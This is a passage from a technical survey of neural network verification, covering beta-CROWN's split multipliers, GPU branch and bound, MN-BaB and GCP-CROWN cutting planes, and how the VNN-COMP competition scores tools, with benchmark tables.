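h1 + h2 + x2 ≤ 1 + (0.5 − β)·(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + 2·|0.5 − β|.

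The bound is still 2 with β = 0 but falls to 1, the exact value, with β = 1/2. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool in optimisation that replaces a hard constraint with a penalty for breaking it.

The general derivation follows the same idea. For robustness, the verifier needs a lower bound on a margin f, so the signs are reversed.

1. Substitute backwards from the output until the bound has the form f ≥ Σ w_j·z_j + constant, where the z_j are the inputs of one layer of ReLUs. For split neurons, use the exact form of the ReLU in the current case.
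2. Give each split neuron a sign s_j, which is +1 for the case z_j ≤ 0 and −1 for the case z_j ≥ 0. The product s_j·z_j is then at most 0 throughout the case. Neurons without a split get s_j = 0.
3. Choose multipliers β_j ≥ 0 and add β_j·s_j·z_j for each neuron. This can only lower the right-hand side, so f ≥ Σ (w_j + β_j·s_j)·z_j + constant.
4. Replace each z_j with its affine definition, relax the ReLUs in the layer below, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for that layer.
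5. At the input, the bound has the form f ≥ (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c. Here β collects all the multipliers, while a, P, q and c come from the network's weights and the relaxations.
6. Minimise over the whole input region and ignore the split constraints. This includes inputs outside the case, which can only lower the minimum, so the result still holds for every input in the case.

For a region in which each input differs from x0 by at most ε, step 6 has a closed formula:

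f ≥ (a + Pβ)·x0 − ε·‖a + Pβ‖₁ + q·β + c,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Gradient ascent then raises this bound by changing the multipliers and slopes together. Setting every multiplier to 0 gives back CROWN, and the only change to CROWN's algorithm is the extra term at each ReLU layer. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the optimum of the linear program with the split constraints included.

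### What makes the search complete

Without multipliers, branch and bound with CROWN's bounds can fail even after splitting every neuron. Xu and colleagues give an example in which two ReLUs receive the same input x from [−1, 1] and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. Splitting both neurons creates four cases. In one of them, the first ReLU is inactive and the second is active, which is possible only when x = 0. Plain propagation ignores this restriction, computes the output as −x over all of [−1, 1], and returns a minimum of −1. With no neurons left to split, the verifier cannot prove that the output is at least 0.

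The verifier in *Fast and Complete* therefore called an LP solver once it had 12,000 open subproblems. Multipliers make this fallback unnecessary. In the example, adding β·x for the constraint x ≤ 0 changes the bound to (β − 1)·x, whose minimum is 0 when β = 1. If no input satisfies the splits, increasing the multipliers can raise the bound without limit, and the verifier closes the subproblem once the bound is above 0.

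Once every unstable neuron has a fixed phase, the bound is a concave function of the multipliers, and gradient ascent with suitable step sizes converges to the exact minimum. Beta-CROWN with branch and bound is therefore complete without an LP solver. This guarantee covers the worst case, in which every unstable neuron must be split. According to Wang and colleagues, a real run usually finishes or times out before then.

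### Thousands of subproblems at once

Bound propagation can process many subproblems at once on a GPU, while an LP solver mostly handles them one at a time on a CPU.

1. Optimise the slopes for the whole problem. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, take n open subproblems and choose a neuron to split in each.
3. Bound the 2n resulting cases in one batch, with 20 gradient steps on the slopes and multipliers.
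4. Close every case with a positive bound and keep the others. If any input along the way has a negative margin, stop and report it as a counterexample.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no subproblem remains open, or until time or memory runs out.

Wang and colleagues set n to 1,024 for three small CIFAR-10 networks and to 8 for a ResNet. They found that recomputing all the intermediate bounds in step 3 took too long, so in their experiments the verifier computed these bounds once, in step 1, and later updated only those of the split neurons. This loosens the bound for each case but lets the verifier examine many more cases, which was worthwhile on most networks.

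On the smallest of the three networks, BaBSR, an earlier verifier that used an LP solver, examined an average of 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds, or roughly 2.3 seconds per branch. With the same rule for choosing neurons, beta-CROWN examined about 510,000 branches in 226 seconds, which is less than half a millisecond per branch.

The search is useful even if it stops early, because the lowest bound among the open subproblems is a valid bound for the whole problem. The complete verifier then acts as an incomplete one, with a bound that usually improves the longer the search runs.

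### Choosing what to split

BaBSR's branching rule, also called BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from that rule, computes bounds for the cases each would create, and picks the one that improves the bound most. On the smallest network, replacing BaBSR's rule with FSB reduced the average number of branches from 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds. Competitors could use both advances. Bak and colleagues report that the University of Oxford's verifier, OVAL, combined FSB with beta-CROWN's bounds in its entry to the 2021 competition.

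When a network has few inputs, alpha-beta-CROWN can split the input region instead. Each piece is still a box, so bounding it requires no multipliers, and the split can narrow the ranges of all neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verifying controllers, describes a GPU processing tens of thousands of these boxes at once. Coarse bounds are enough to prove the property on most of the region, and only the difficult parts need very small boxes.

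### Exact optimisation on small networks

On some small networks, MILP is fast enough to help. In the team's 2021 entry, Gurobi ran on the CPU and computed the tightest possible input bounds for as many neurons as the time limit allowed. Gradient ascent on the GPU computed bounds for the rest. This refinement resembled ERAN's, but the team's verifier then started branch and bound from the tighter bounds.

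The team did not use an LP solver to tighten bounds, because jointly optimised slopes could already do better than a typical LP verifier. According to the entry that Müller and colleagues reproduce, the team needed Gurobi for four benchmarks in 2021 and only one in 2022, although another benchmark in 2022 required IBM's optimiser CPLEX.

### Bounds for other architectures

The procedure so far assumes a simple chain of layers. Researchers had extended linear bounds to residual networks, recurrent networks and Transformers, but they derived and programmed the method separately for each architecture. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) automated this work in a library called auto_LiRPA (LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis"). Alpha-beta-CROWN uses this library for all its linear bounds.

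The library represents a network as a graph of operations and has a rule for each type of operation that turns a linear bound on its output into a linear bound on its inputs. It starts at the network's output and applies these rules backwards. If several operations use the same value, the library adds up their coefficients before moving on to the operation that produced it. Deep-learning software such as PyTorch computes gradients in much the same way, so a user who defines a network in PyTorch does not have to derive its bounds by hand.

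Bounding a nonlinear operation requires lower and upper bounds, l and u, on its input, and computing these with a separate backward pass for each operation can be slow. Auto_LiRPA can instead compute them by interval arithmetic or by carrying linear bounds forwards from the input, and use a backward pass only for the final output.

PyTorch records every step, so it can also compute how the final bound changes with each slope and multiplier. This made gradient ascent easy to add. But ERAN's developers had written GPUPoly in CUDA C++, a lower-level language. Xu, Zhang and colleagues say that computing the gradients there would have required manual work.

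A method that can bound an architecture may still give loose bounds. Xu, Shi and colleagues tested networks that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, allowing up to six words to be replaced with synonyms. For a normally trained Transformer, the best of their methods verified 38.7 percent of the test sentences. For a normally trained LSTM, a type of recurrent network, none verified more than 0.6 percent. Training the networks for certification raised both figures to about 77 percent.

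The 2026 version of alpha-beta-CROWN still has auto_LiRPA, optimised slopes and beta multipliers at its core. Ladner and colleagues list three later additions. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS tighten the bounds with further constraints, and GenBaB extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. Another addition, Clip-and-Verify, tightens intermediate bounds during the search, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

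### The first speed tests

Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested optimised slopes on three CIFAR-10 networks called Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756). Each task was to prove that no perturbation up to a given size could make the network score one particular wrong class above the correct one. Every verifier had an hour per task. BaBSR and GNN-online computed bounds with an LP solver, and GNN-online also used a trained neural network to choose its splits. BDD+ solved the relaxed problem on a GPU with a slower iterative method. The table gives average times in seconds, with the percentage of timeouts in brackets. BaBSR solved the easy tasks within 800 seconds and took more than 2,400 on the hard ones.

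| Verifier | Base, easy | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 523 (0%) | 2,875 (35%) | 3,326 (50%) | 2,855 (54%) |
| GNN-online | 207 (0%) | 1,255 (16%) | 1,642 (19%) | 1,846 (18%) |
| BDD+ | 16 (0%) | 628 (13%) | 511 (11%) | 230 (4%) |
| *Fast and Complete* | 12 (0%) | 634 (13%) | 375 (9%) | 82 (2%) |

The new verifier was 4.5 to 44 times as fast as BaBSR. Its lead over BDD+ was much smaller, ranging from none on the hard Base tasks to a factor of 2.8 on Deep. Much of the advantage over older verifiers therefore came from replacing the LP solver with a method that runs on a GPU.

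The full speed-up required both optimised slopes and large parallel batches. Optimised slopes without batches made the verifier 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR. Large batches with unoptimised slopes were slightly slower than BaBSR on every set of tasks, because the loose bounds closed too few branches.

### What the multipliers added

Wang and colleagues used the same three networks, with 100 properties each and the same one-hour limit. BaDNB, another GPU verifier, combined BDD+ with FSB.

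| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| ERAN | 806 (5%) | 632 (9%) | 546 (0%) |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| BaDNB | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) |
| Beta-CROWN with FSB | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

Beta-CROWN was 20, 37 and 483 times as fast as BaBSR on the three networks, and about twice as fast as BaDNB. These ratios are approximate because the other verifiers' times came from earlier publications, not from runs on the same machine. ERAN's times came from the 2020 competition, in which each team ran its own tool. On Base, ERAN had fewer timeouts than *Fast and Complete* despite a longer average time, which suggests ERAN's tighter bounds still helped on hard instances.

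Tests of beta-CROWN's separate parts give a cleaner comparison because they all ran on one machine. Optimising the multipliers had a greater effect than optimising the slopes. Jointly optimising the intermediate bounds reduced the average time from 140 to 118 seconds on Base and from 91 to 78 seconds on Wide, but slightly increased it on Deep, where the instances were already easy.

Running beta-CROWN on a single CPU core instead of a GPU raised the average time from 118 to 249 seconds on Base and from 5.7 to 47 seconds on Deep. Even on one core, it was much faster than BaBSR. On Base, the GPU examined 26 times as many branches as the CPU core, but timeouts fell only from 4 percent to 3 percent. The number of branches grows so quickly on the hardest instances that extra hardware alone solves few of them.

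### Verified accuracy

Wang and colleagues also compared beta-CROWN with incomplete verifiers on the 1,000 images per dataset that ERAN's developers had used. The table covers the same five networks as the PRIMA table in the previous section and shows the share of images each method verified, with the average time in brackets.

| Network | PRIMA | Beta-CROWN with FSB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
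| MNIST 5×100 | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) | 84.2% |
| MNIST 8×200 | 62.4% (395 s) | 73.5% (95 s) | 91.1% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7.0 s) | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 48.3% (176 s) | 51.6% (15 s) | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 24.8% (1.7 s) | 24.8% (1.6 s) | 24.8% |

The PRIMA figures mostly come from a 2021 preprint. The published version verified 64.0 percent on ConvSmall, still well below beta-CROWN. Each beta-CROWN bound relaxes neurons one at a time, which is weaker than PRIMA's relaxation, but splitting made up for this, and beta-CROWN settled nearly every image on that network.

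The large gains on the two fully connected networks, 5×100 and 8×200, also came from computing intermediate bounds with MILP, which took 80 percent of the verifier's time budget before it began to split. Many images remained undecided on both networks, 17.6 percent of the total for 8×200.

A separate test compared beta-CROWN with SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite programming, on seven adversarially trained networks. Semidefinite relaxations can be tighter than linear ones but take far more computation. SDP-FO needed more than 20 hours per image, while beta-CROWN averaged 6 to 50 seconds. Beta-CROWN also verified more images on all seven networks. The difference was largest on an MNIST network, where beta-CROWN verified 70.5 percent and SDP-FO 43.4 percent.

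PRIMA was also behind on all seven, although its developers had reported a lead on a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 neurons. Wang and colleagues tested a network of that size, called CNN-A-Mix, on 200 images, and beta-CROWN scored 41.5 percent to PRIMA's 37.5 percent. They say that PRIMA's better result came from a selection of 100 images, and that the same command produced a different result on their 200.

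## How did MN-BaB and GCP-CROWN add multi-neuron constraints to branch and bound?

ERAN had strong constraints but needed an LP solver to use them, whereas beta-CROWN could bound thousands of cases per second but relaxed the neurons one at a time. In 2022, ETH's new verifier, MN-BaB, used PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints in a GPU search similar to beta-CROWN's. The same year, the alpha-beta-CROWN team wrote GCP-CROWN, which let their verifier use cutting planes in its search. Cutting planes, or cuts, are extra inequalities that an optimiser derives to tighten the relaxation of a MILP. Both methods attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, as beta-CROWN does for each split, so they can compute bounds without an LP solver.

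### A multiplier for each PRIMA constraint

In the small network of the earlier sections, the single-neuron relaxation gives y = h1 + h2 an upper bound of 3, although the true maximum is 2. The constraint 2·h1 + 2·h2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2 closes this gap. To use it without an LP solver, choose a multiplier γ ≥ 0 and subtract γ times the difference between the two sides:

y ≤ h1 + h2 − γ(2·h1 + 2·h2 − z1 − z2 − 2) = (1 − 2γ)(h1 + h2) + γ(z1 + z2) + 2γ.

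The bracketed term after the first γ is never positive for a real input, so the subtraction can only raise the right-hand side and the bound stays valid. If γ is at most 1/2, the weight on h1 + h2 is nonnegative, and the usual upper lines h ≤ 0.5·z + 1 give y ≤ x1 + 2 − 2γ, which has a maximum of 3 − 2γ. Raising γ from 0 to 1/2 therefore lowers the bound from 3 to 2 without a split.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, by Claudio Ferrari, Mark Niklas Müller, Nikola Jovanović and Martin Vechev, gives the general procedure. Backward substitution produces a lower bound f ≥ a·h + c, where h is the vector of outputs of one ReLU layer. The multi-neuron constraints for that layer have the form P·h + R·z ≤ p, with one row per constraint.

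1. Add γ·(P·h + R·z − p), with one multiplier γ ≥ 0 per constraint. The weights on the outputs become a + γP.
2. Replace each output with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of the new weight.
3. Add the beta terms for the splits, β·S·z, where S holds the sign of each split.
4. Substitute the affine definition of z and go on to the layer below.

If D holds the slopes of the lines and e their intercepts, one pass through a ReLU layer gives

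f ≥ ((a + γP)·D + γR + βS)·z + (a + γP)·e − γ·p + c.

The bound is again linear at the network's input, so beta-CROWN's closed formula gives its minimum. Gradient ascent on the GPU then tunes the slopes, β, and γ together. If every γ is 0, the bound has the same form as beta-CROWN's. MN-BaB is complete for the same reason beta-CROWN is.

MN-BaB still computes PRIMA's constraints on the CPU, according to the team's competition entry in Müller and colleagues. It looks for a counterexample with an attack, bounds each subproblem with plain DeepPoly, and then refines that bound with the multipliers. It also runs the network on the input that minimises the refined bound to check whether that input is a counterexample.

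### Choosing a split by its constraints and its cost

The branching rules BaBSR and FSB estimate how much a split would improve a bound built from single-neuron relaxations. That estimate can be wrong once multi-neuron constraints have tightened the relaxation. Ferrari and colleagues therefore use active constraint score branching (ACS), which scores neurons by the constraints that affect the current bound.

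A constraint with a positive multiplier after optimisation is active: it holds with equality at the optimum, and the bound depends on it. The score of neuron j adds up its weighted coefficients in these constraints, on both its output and its input:

s_j = |(γP)_j| + |(γR)_j|.

In the small network with γ = 1/2, each neuron has coefficient 2 on its output and −1 on its input, so both neurons have a score of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. Splitting a high-scoring neuron makes its ReLU exact and tightens the constraints that the bound depends on most. Computing the scores requires no further pass through the network.

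MN-BaB then allows for the cost of the split. After a split in layer k, the bounds on that layer and all earlier ones stay the same, but MN-BaB recomputes the bounds on every later layer. Beta-CROWN's experiments skipped this work and updated only the split neurons. Ferrari and colleagues estimate the number of operations as

Σ 2·d_i·C_i, summed over the layers i after k,

where d_i is the number of neurons in layer i and C_i is the cost of one substitution from that layer back to the input. The factor 2 covers the lower and upper bounds. Cost-adjusted branching (CAB) divides each neuron's score by this estimate and picks the highest result. Between two neurons with equal scores it prefers the one in the later layer, where a split leaves fewer bounds to recompute. CAB works with any branching score, so other verifiers could use it too.

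### MN-BaB's experiments

The main experiments used 1,000 test images per network, or 100 for the three residual networks (ResNets). The table shows the percentage of images each verifier proved robust, with average seconds per image in brackets. The MN-BaB column shows results with ACS and CAB.

| Network | ε | ERAN | Beta-CROWN | MN-BaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 73.2 (38) | 71.6 (46) | 70.3 (26) | 73.2 |
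| MNIST ConvBig | 0.30 | 78.6 (6) | 77.7 (78) | 77.2 (46) | 78.6 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.18 | 0.5 (142) | – | 17.6 (91) | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 47.2 (54) | 46.3 (18) | 45.8 (18) | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 2/255 | 48.2 (128) | 50.3 (55) | 51.5 (37) | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-A | 1/255 | 45 (115) | 52 (263) | 55 (171) | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-B | 1/255 | 66 (49) | 67 (106) | 67 (38) | 71 |
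| CIFAR-10 ResNet8-A | 1/255 | 11 (363) | 18 (497) | 23 (371) | 70 |

The abstract's gain of "up to 28%" matches the last row, where MN-BaB verified 23 of 100 images and beta-CROWN verified 18. This is a relative gain and amounts to only five more images, while 47 images on that network had neither a proof nor a known counterexample.

The older ERAN, using a partial MILP encoding, did better than every branch-and-bound verifier on both ConvSmall networks and on MNIST ConvBig, and it settled every image on the two MNIST networks. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that these established test networks had become too easy to be useful, and trained the three ResNets as harder ones. The ResNets have between 10,000 and 12,000 neurons. The two "A" networks had weaker adversarial training than ResNet6-B, which left them more accurate but harder to verify.

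MN-BaB's lead on CIFAR-10 ConvBig is doubtful because the beta-CROWN figures for the non-residual networks come from an early version of the beta-CROWN paper. The later version reports 51.6 percent on ConvBig, level with MN-BaB. The evidence for MN-BaB's advantage over beta-CROWN is therefore limited to two networks and eight images. MN-BaB may also have an advantage on ConvSuper, but Ferrari and colleagues found no beta-CROWN configuration that fitted in memory for that network.

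A second experiment on the ResNet6 networks separated the effects of the constraints from those of the branching rules. The results are the number of images verified out of 100, with the average time in seconds in brackets.

| Branching | PRIMA constraints | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 30 (0.4) | 58 (0.7) |
| None | yes | 39 (13) | 61 (4.1) |
| BaBSR | no | 42 (247) | 61 (78) |
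| BaBSR | yes | 47 (213) | 63 (66) |
| BaBSR with CAB | no | 46 (219) | 63 (65) |
| BaBSR with CAB | yes | 48 (203) | 65 (51) |
| ACS | yes | 51 (186) | 65 (52) |
| ACS with CAB | yes | 55 (171) | 67 (38) |

On ResNet6-B, multi-neuron constraints without branching verified as many images as BaBSR branching without constraints, in about a twentieth of the time. With branching, adding the constraints verified two to five more images. Replacing BaBSR with ACS verified another seven on ResNet6-A when both used CAB. Much of MN-BaB's gain therefore came from choosing better splits, although ACS needs constraints to score. FSB, the branching rule that had worked well for beta-CROWN, did worse than ACS on both networks.

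The number of subproblems fell much more than the running time. With the multi-neuron constraints, the verifier needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer subproblems to reach the same lower bound. ACS reduced the number by another factor of 10 to 100 on about three quarters of the ResNet6-A properties and all the ResNet6-B properties. Yet adding the constraints to BaBSR cut the average time by only about 15 percent, because each bound takes longer to compute and images that time out with both methods dominate the average. On individual hard properties, full MN-BaB was up to 33 times as fast as the version with single-neuron constraints and BaBSR.

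### General cuts in bound propagation

The alpha-beta-CROWN team turned to stronger constraints after noticing that ordinary MILP solvers sometimes finished quickly, sometimes with hardly any branching, on instances where the best neural network verifiers timed out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, traced this to the cuts these solvers generate before they branch.

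A valid cut removes points from the relaxation but none that the real network can produce. In the small network, h1 ≤ 1 + x2 is valid because if the first ReLU is active, h1 equals x1 + x2 and x1 is at most 1, and if it is inactive, h1 is 0 and x2 is at least −1. The same argument gives h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two cuts gives y ≤ 2. Each cut involves only one ReLU, but it also uses the network input x2 directly, while the triangle relaxation uses x2 only through z.

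GCP-CROWN accepts any linear inequality over the network's values. With b as the 0-or-1 variable that records whether a ReLU is active, a cut has the form

Σ (H_j·z_j + G_j·h_j + Q_j·b_j) ≤ d,

where the sum can include neurons from any layer, and inputs of the network can appear as well. The verifier again chooses a multiplier γ ≥ 0 and adds γ times the left side minus the right to its lower bound. As the substitution moves backwards, it picks up each neuron's share of the cut on reaching that neuron's layer.

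The terms in h and z behave as they do in MN-BaB. The terms in b need a new step, because ordinary bound propagation has no such variable. The MILP encoding gives two upper bounds on an unstable ReLU, h ≤ z − l(1 − b) and h ≤ u·b. Any weighted average of them is also valid. With weight w on the first, b cancels if w = u/(u − l), and what remains is exactly the upper edge of the triangle. If a cut adds a term γQ·b, and h enters the lower bound with weight −c for some c > 0, the weight that makes b cancel becomes

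w = (u − γQ/c)/(u − l).

The cut therefore shifts and tilts the upper line of the relaxation. If this formula gives a weight outside [0, 1], the verifier uses the nearest endpoint and assumes the worse of b = 0 and b = 1 for the remainder. These steps have a closed form, so they run on a GPU, and gradient ascent can tune γ. Because of the closed form, even the best multipliers may not quite reach the optimum of the full linear program.

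Split constraints and PRIMA constraints are both special cases. The split z_j ≤ 0 is a cut with H_j = 1 and all other coefficients 0. A PRIMA constraint has a few nonzero H and G coefficients in a single layer and no terms in b. Ferrari and colleagues had also noted that their method extends easily to linear constraints over neurons in arbitrary layers. GCP-CROWN's main mathematical addition is therefore its treatment of b, which MILP solvers use heavily in their cuts.

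### Taking cuts from a MILP solver

Zhang and colleagues took their cuts from IBM's CPLEX, because Gurobi, which is usually faster on these problems, cannot export its cuts.

1. The verifier encodes the problem as a MILP and starts one CPLEX process on the CPU for each wrong class still to be ruled out, with branching switched off.
2. Meanwhile, the GPU starts branch and bound with beta-CROWN's bounds, without waiting for CPLEX.
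3. At each round, the verifier collects any new cuts and includes them in all later bounds. CPLEX derives them for the unsplit problem, so they also hold in every subproblem.
4. If CPLEX produces no cuts, the search continues as ordinary beta-CROWN.

The cuts improve over time, so the verifier works on the easiest subproblems and wrong classes first. Most verifiers start with the hardest subproblems, but here that would create many difficult cases before the strong cuts are available.

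Branching fixes some of the b variables at 0 or 1. In a later paper from the same line of work, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) report that the original formulas did not allow for cuts containing these fixed variables, which could lead to incorrect results. They extended the bound with additional multipliers for the fixed variables.

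### GCP-CROWN on oval20 and oval21

The oval20 test set consists of the Base, Wide and Deep properties from beta-CROWN's tests, and the time limit is again one hour. The table gives average time and average number of branches. The middle column shows results for Gurobi solving the complete MILP, using neuron bounds from optimised slopes.

| Network | Beta-CROWN | Gurobi | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
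| Base | 118 s; 208,018 | 336 s; 8,523 | 4.1 s; 2,581 |
| Wide | 78 s; 116,913 | 204 s; 2,030 | 3.0 s; 2,095 |
| Deep | 5.7 s; 41 | 77 s; 1,364 | 3.9 s; 111 |

GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every property in the set. Its average time on Base was 29 times lower than beta-CROWN's, mostly because beta-CROWN timed out on 3 percent of the properties. Those timeouts account for 108 seconds of beta-CROWN's 118-second average, and it averaged about 10 seconds on the remaining properties. On Deep, where beta-CROWN had no timeouts, the gain was small and GCP-CROWN used more branches. The cuts helped most on the few properties where splitting alone had made little progress.

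The oval21 set has many more such properties. The team behind the OVAL verifier designed it, choosing a perturbation size for each image that was large enough for simple bounds to fail but small enough that an attack would usually fail too. The set has 30 instances and a time limit of 720 seconds, and at most 27 of the instances could be proved.

| Verifier | Instances proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
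| ERAN | 6 | 234 s |
| MN-BaB | 10 | 435 s |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, 2021 version | 11 | 395 s |
| Gurobi with optimised slopes | 15 | 301 s |
| Venus2 | 17 | 387 s |
| GCP-CROWN | 23 | 145 s |

The paper's text gives 22 for GCP-CROWN. The figures for ERAN and alpha-beta-CROWN come from the 2021 competition, on different hardware. Gurobi proved four more instances than any 2021 competitor, which supports the team's view that cuts were what the other verifiers lacked. Venus2, from Imperial College London, also uses a MILP solver and adds cuts based on dependencies between neurons.

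Zhang and colleagues examined the cuts on the 39 oval21 properties that optimised slopes could not prove, each covering one image and one wrong class. CPLEX supplied an average of 1,683 cuts per property. The cuts raised the average lower bound, initially −2.54, by 0.51 and proved only 4 properties without branching. For the others, they helped by closing branches earlier.

Of the 65,647 cuts, 99.5 percent connected several layers. Every cut contained at least one b variable, so none had the form of a PRIMA constraint.

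### Comparing the two methods

The MN-BaB paper predates GCP-CROWN, so it doesn't compare the two. Zhang and colleagues tested MN-BaB on oval21 and on a set of adversarially trained networks, with 200 images per network. They obtained MN-BaB results for four of the adversarially trained networks, all CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 2/255. The table shows the percentage verified and the average time in seconds.

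| Network | Beta-CROWN | MN-BaB | GCP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 44.0 (5.8) | 42.5 (68) | 48.5 (9.8) | 50.0 |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0 (5.6) | 46.0 (38) | 48.5 (5.7) | 49.5 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 41.5 (50) | 35.0 (140) | 47.5 (29) | 53.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 50.5 (5.9) | 49.0 (71) | 55.5 (12) | 57.5 |

MN-BaB had 600 seconds per image and GCP-CROWN only 200, so the time limit does not explain the difference. More surprisingly, MN-BaB never beat plain beta-CROWN here, although it had done so on two of its own ResNets. One likely reason is that these four networks have only two convolutional layers, so a split simplifies the problem a great deal, which favours fast bounds over tight ones. Ferrari and colleagues had found that tighter bounds help most on larger networks, where each split achieves less. Each team also ran the other's tool, and a verifier's settings can matter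 a lot. Zhang and colleagues report no MN-BaB result for residual networks, the type on which it had done best.

The 2022 competition is a partial check, because each team configured its own tool. On two sets of ResNet instances proposed by the MN-BaB team, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 20 and 28 properties, while MN-BaB proved 18 and 27. Alpha-beta-CROWN needed CPLEX only for oval21, so it achieved these ResNet results without solver cuts. On oval21, it proved 25 instances to MN-BaB's 19.

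PRIMA uses a fixed procedure for groups of three neurons, so it can produce constraints even for networks too large for a MILP solver, and it also supports tanh and sigmoid. But it builds constraints for the input region in general, without selecting those that would help verify a given property. CPLEX searches for cuts that tighten one particular margin, and these can connect neurons in any layers, but it needs a MILP encoding of the whole network. GCP-CROWN offsets some of the added computation time by running CPLEX on processor cores that would otherwise be mostly idle.

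Zhou and colleagues ran beta-CROWN with and without solver cuts on the same hardware to measure where the cuts stop being useful. The networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, image datasets with 100 and 200 classes, have up to 31.6 million parameters, while those in oval21 have only a few thousand neurons. The table gives the number of instances proved.

| Benchmark | Beta-CROWN | With CPLEX cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
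|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval21, 2022 sample | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

CPLEX cuts added five proofs on the small networks and none on the large ones, where the solver may not return any cuts before the deadline. Even among small networks, the cuts suit only some tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered only two of the eight scored benchmarks of 2021 suitable for their method. Two others needed the input region to be split, three had networks small enough for a MILP solver to solve directly, and one consisted mostly of properties with counterexamples.

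BICCOS, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, obtains cuts from the search itself. Suppose one search tree for the small network splits z1 first and proves y ≤ 2.5 in the case z1 ≤ 0. Any counterexample must then have the first ReLU active, which gives the cut b1 ≥ 1. The cut excludes some real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour already shown to be safe. It is useless in the rest of the same tree, where z1 ≥ 0 already holds. In a second tree that splits z2 first, the bound for the case z2 ≥ 0 is 3. Adding the cut makes both ReLUs active and lowers the bound to 2, which is enough to verify that case.

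BICCOS therefore grows several shallow trees before the main search and shares cuts among them. It also tries to shorten each cut by dropping splits and checking whether the proof still works, since a cut with fewer neurons excludes more cases. On the large networks, BICCOS proved two to six more instances than beta-CROWN. On oval21, it proved only 22 instances with its own cuts, and needed CPLEX cuts as well to reach the 26 in the table.

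Multi-neuron bounds, such as those from PRIMA-style constraints, add significant running time when a verifier computes them for every neuron. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing them only for the neurons on which the verifier would otherwise have branched.

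## How does VNN-COMP score the tools, and does the score reward correct answers?

In VNN-COMP, a verifier earns 10 points for each instance it settles correctly and loses 100 or 150 points for a wrong answer. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a tool's claim that a property holds unless another tool refutes it. A tool can therefore earn points for a false verdict, or for a true one that it has not proved.

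### From instances to an overall score

In 2020, each team ran its own tool and reported the results. Since 2021, the organisers have run every tool in Amazon's cloud. Bak and colleagues describe the 2021 rules, and Müller and colleagues describe the 2022 rules. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes the last major change to the points, and the point values introduced then still applied in 2026.

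| Rule | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property proved | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Counterexample found | 10, or 1 if a simple attack succeeds | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | −100 | −100 | −150 |
| Fastest and second-fastest tool | +2 and +1 | +2 and +1 | no bonus |
| Start-up time | subtracted from the running time | subtracted from the running time | only adjusts the time limit |
| Counterexample file | not required | required | required |

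A tool scores 0 on an instance if it times out, crashes or returns "unknown". Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and the limits for a whole benchmark should add up to no more than six hours. In 2026, two benchmarks exceeded that, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours.

The 1-point rule of 2021 affected many instances. On ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark, random testing found 28 of the 47 counterexamples, so each of those 28 was worth 1 point, plus up to 2 for speed. The speed bonus could therefore be twice the points for the correct answer. Since 2022, every counterexample has been worth 10 points, however easy it is to find.

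The organisers divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points there and multiply by 100. A tool's overall score is the sum of these benchmark scores, so each benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size. In 2026, Cersyve, a benchmark on safety certificates for controllers, had 12 instances, and safeNLP, a benchmark on sentence classifiers, had 1,080. The best tools solved all of Cersyve, so each instance a tool solved there added 8.3 to its overall score. Each solved safeNLP instance added only about 0.09 if the best tool solved them all.

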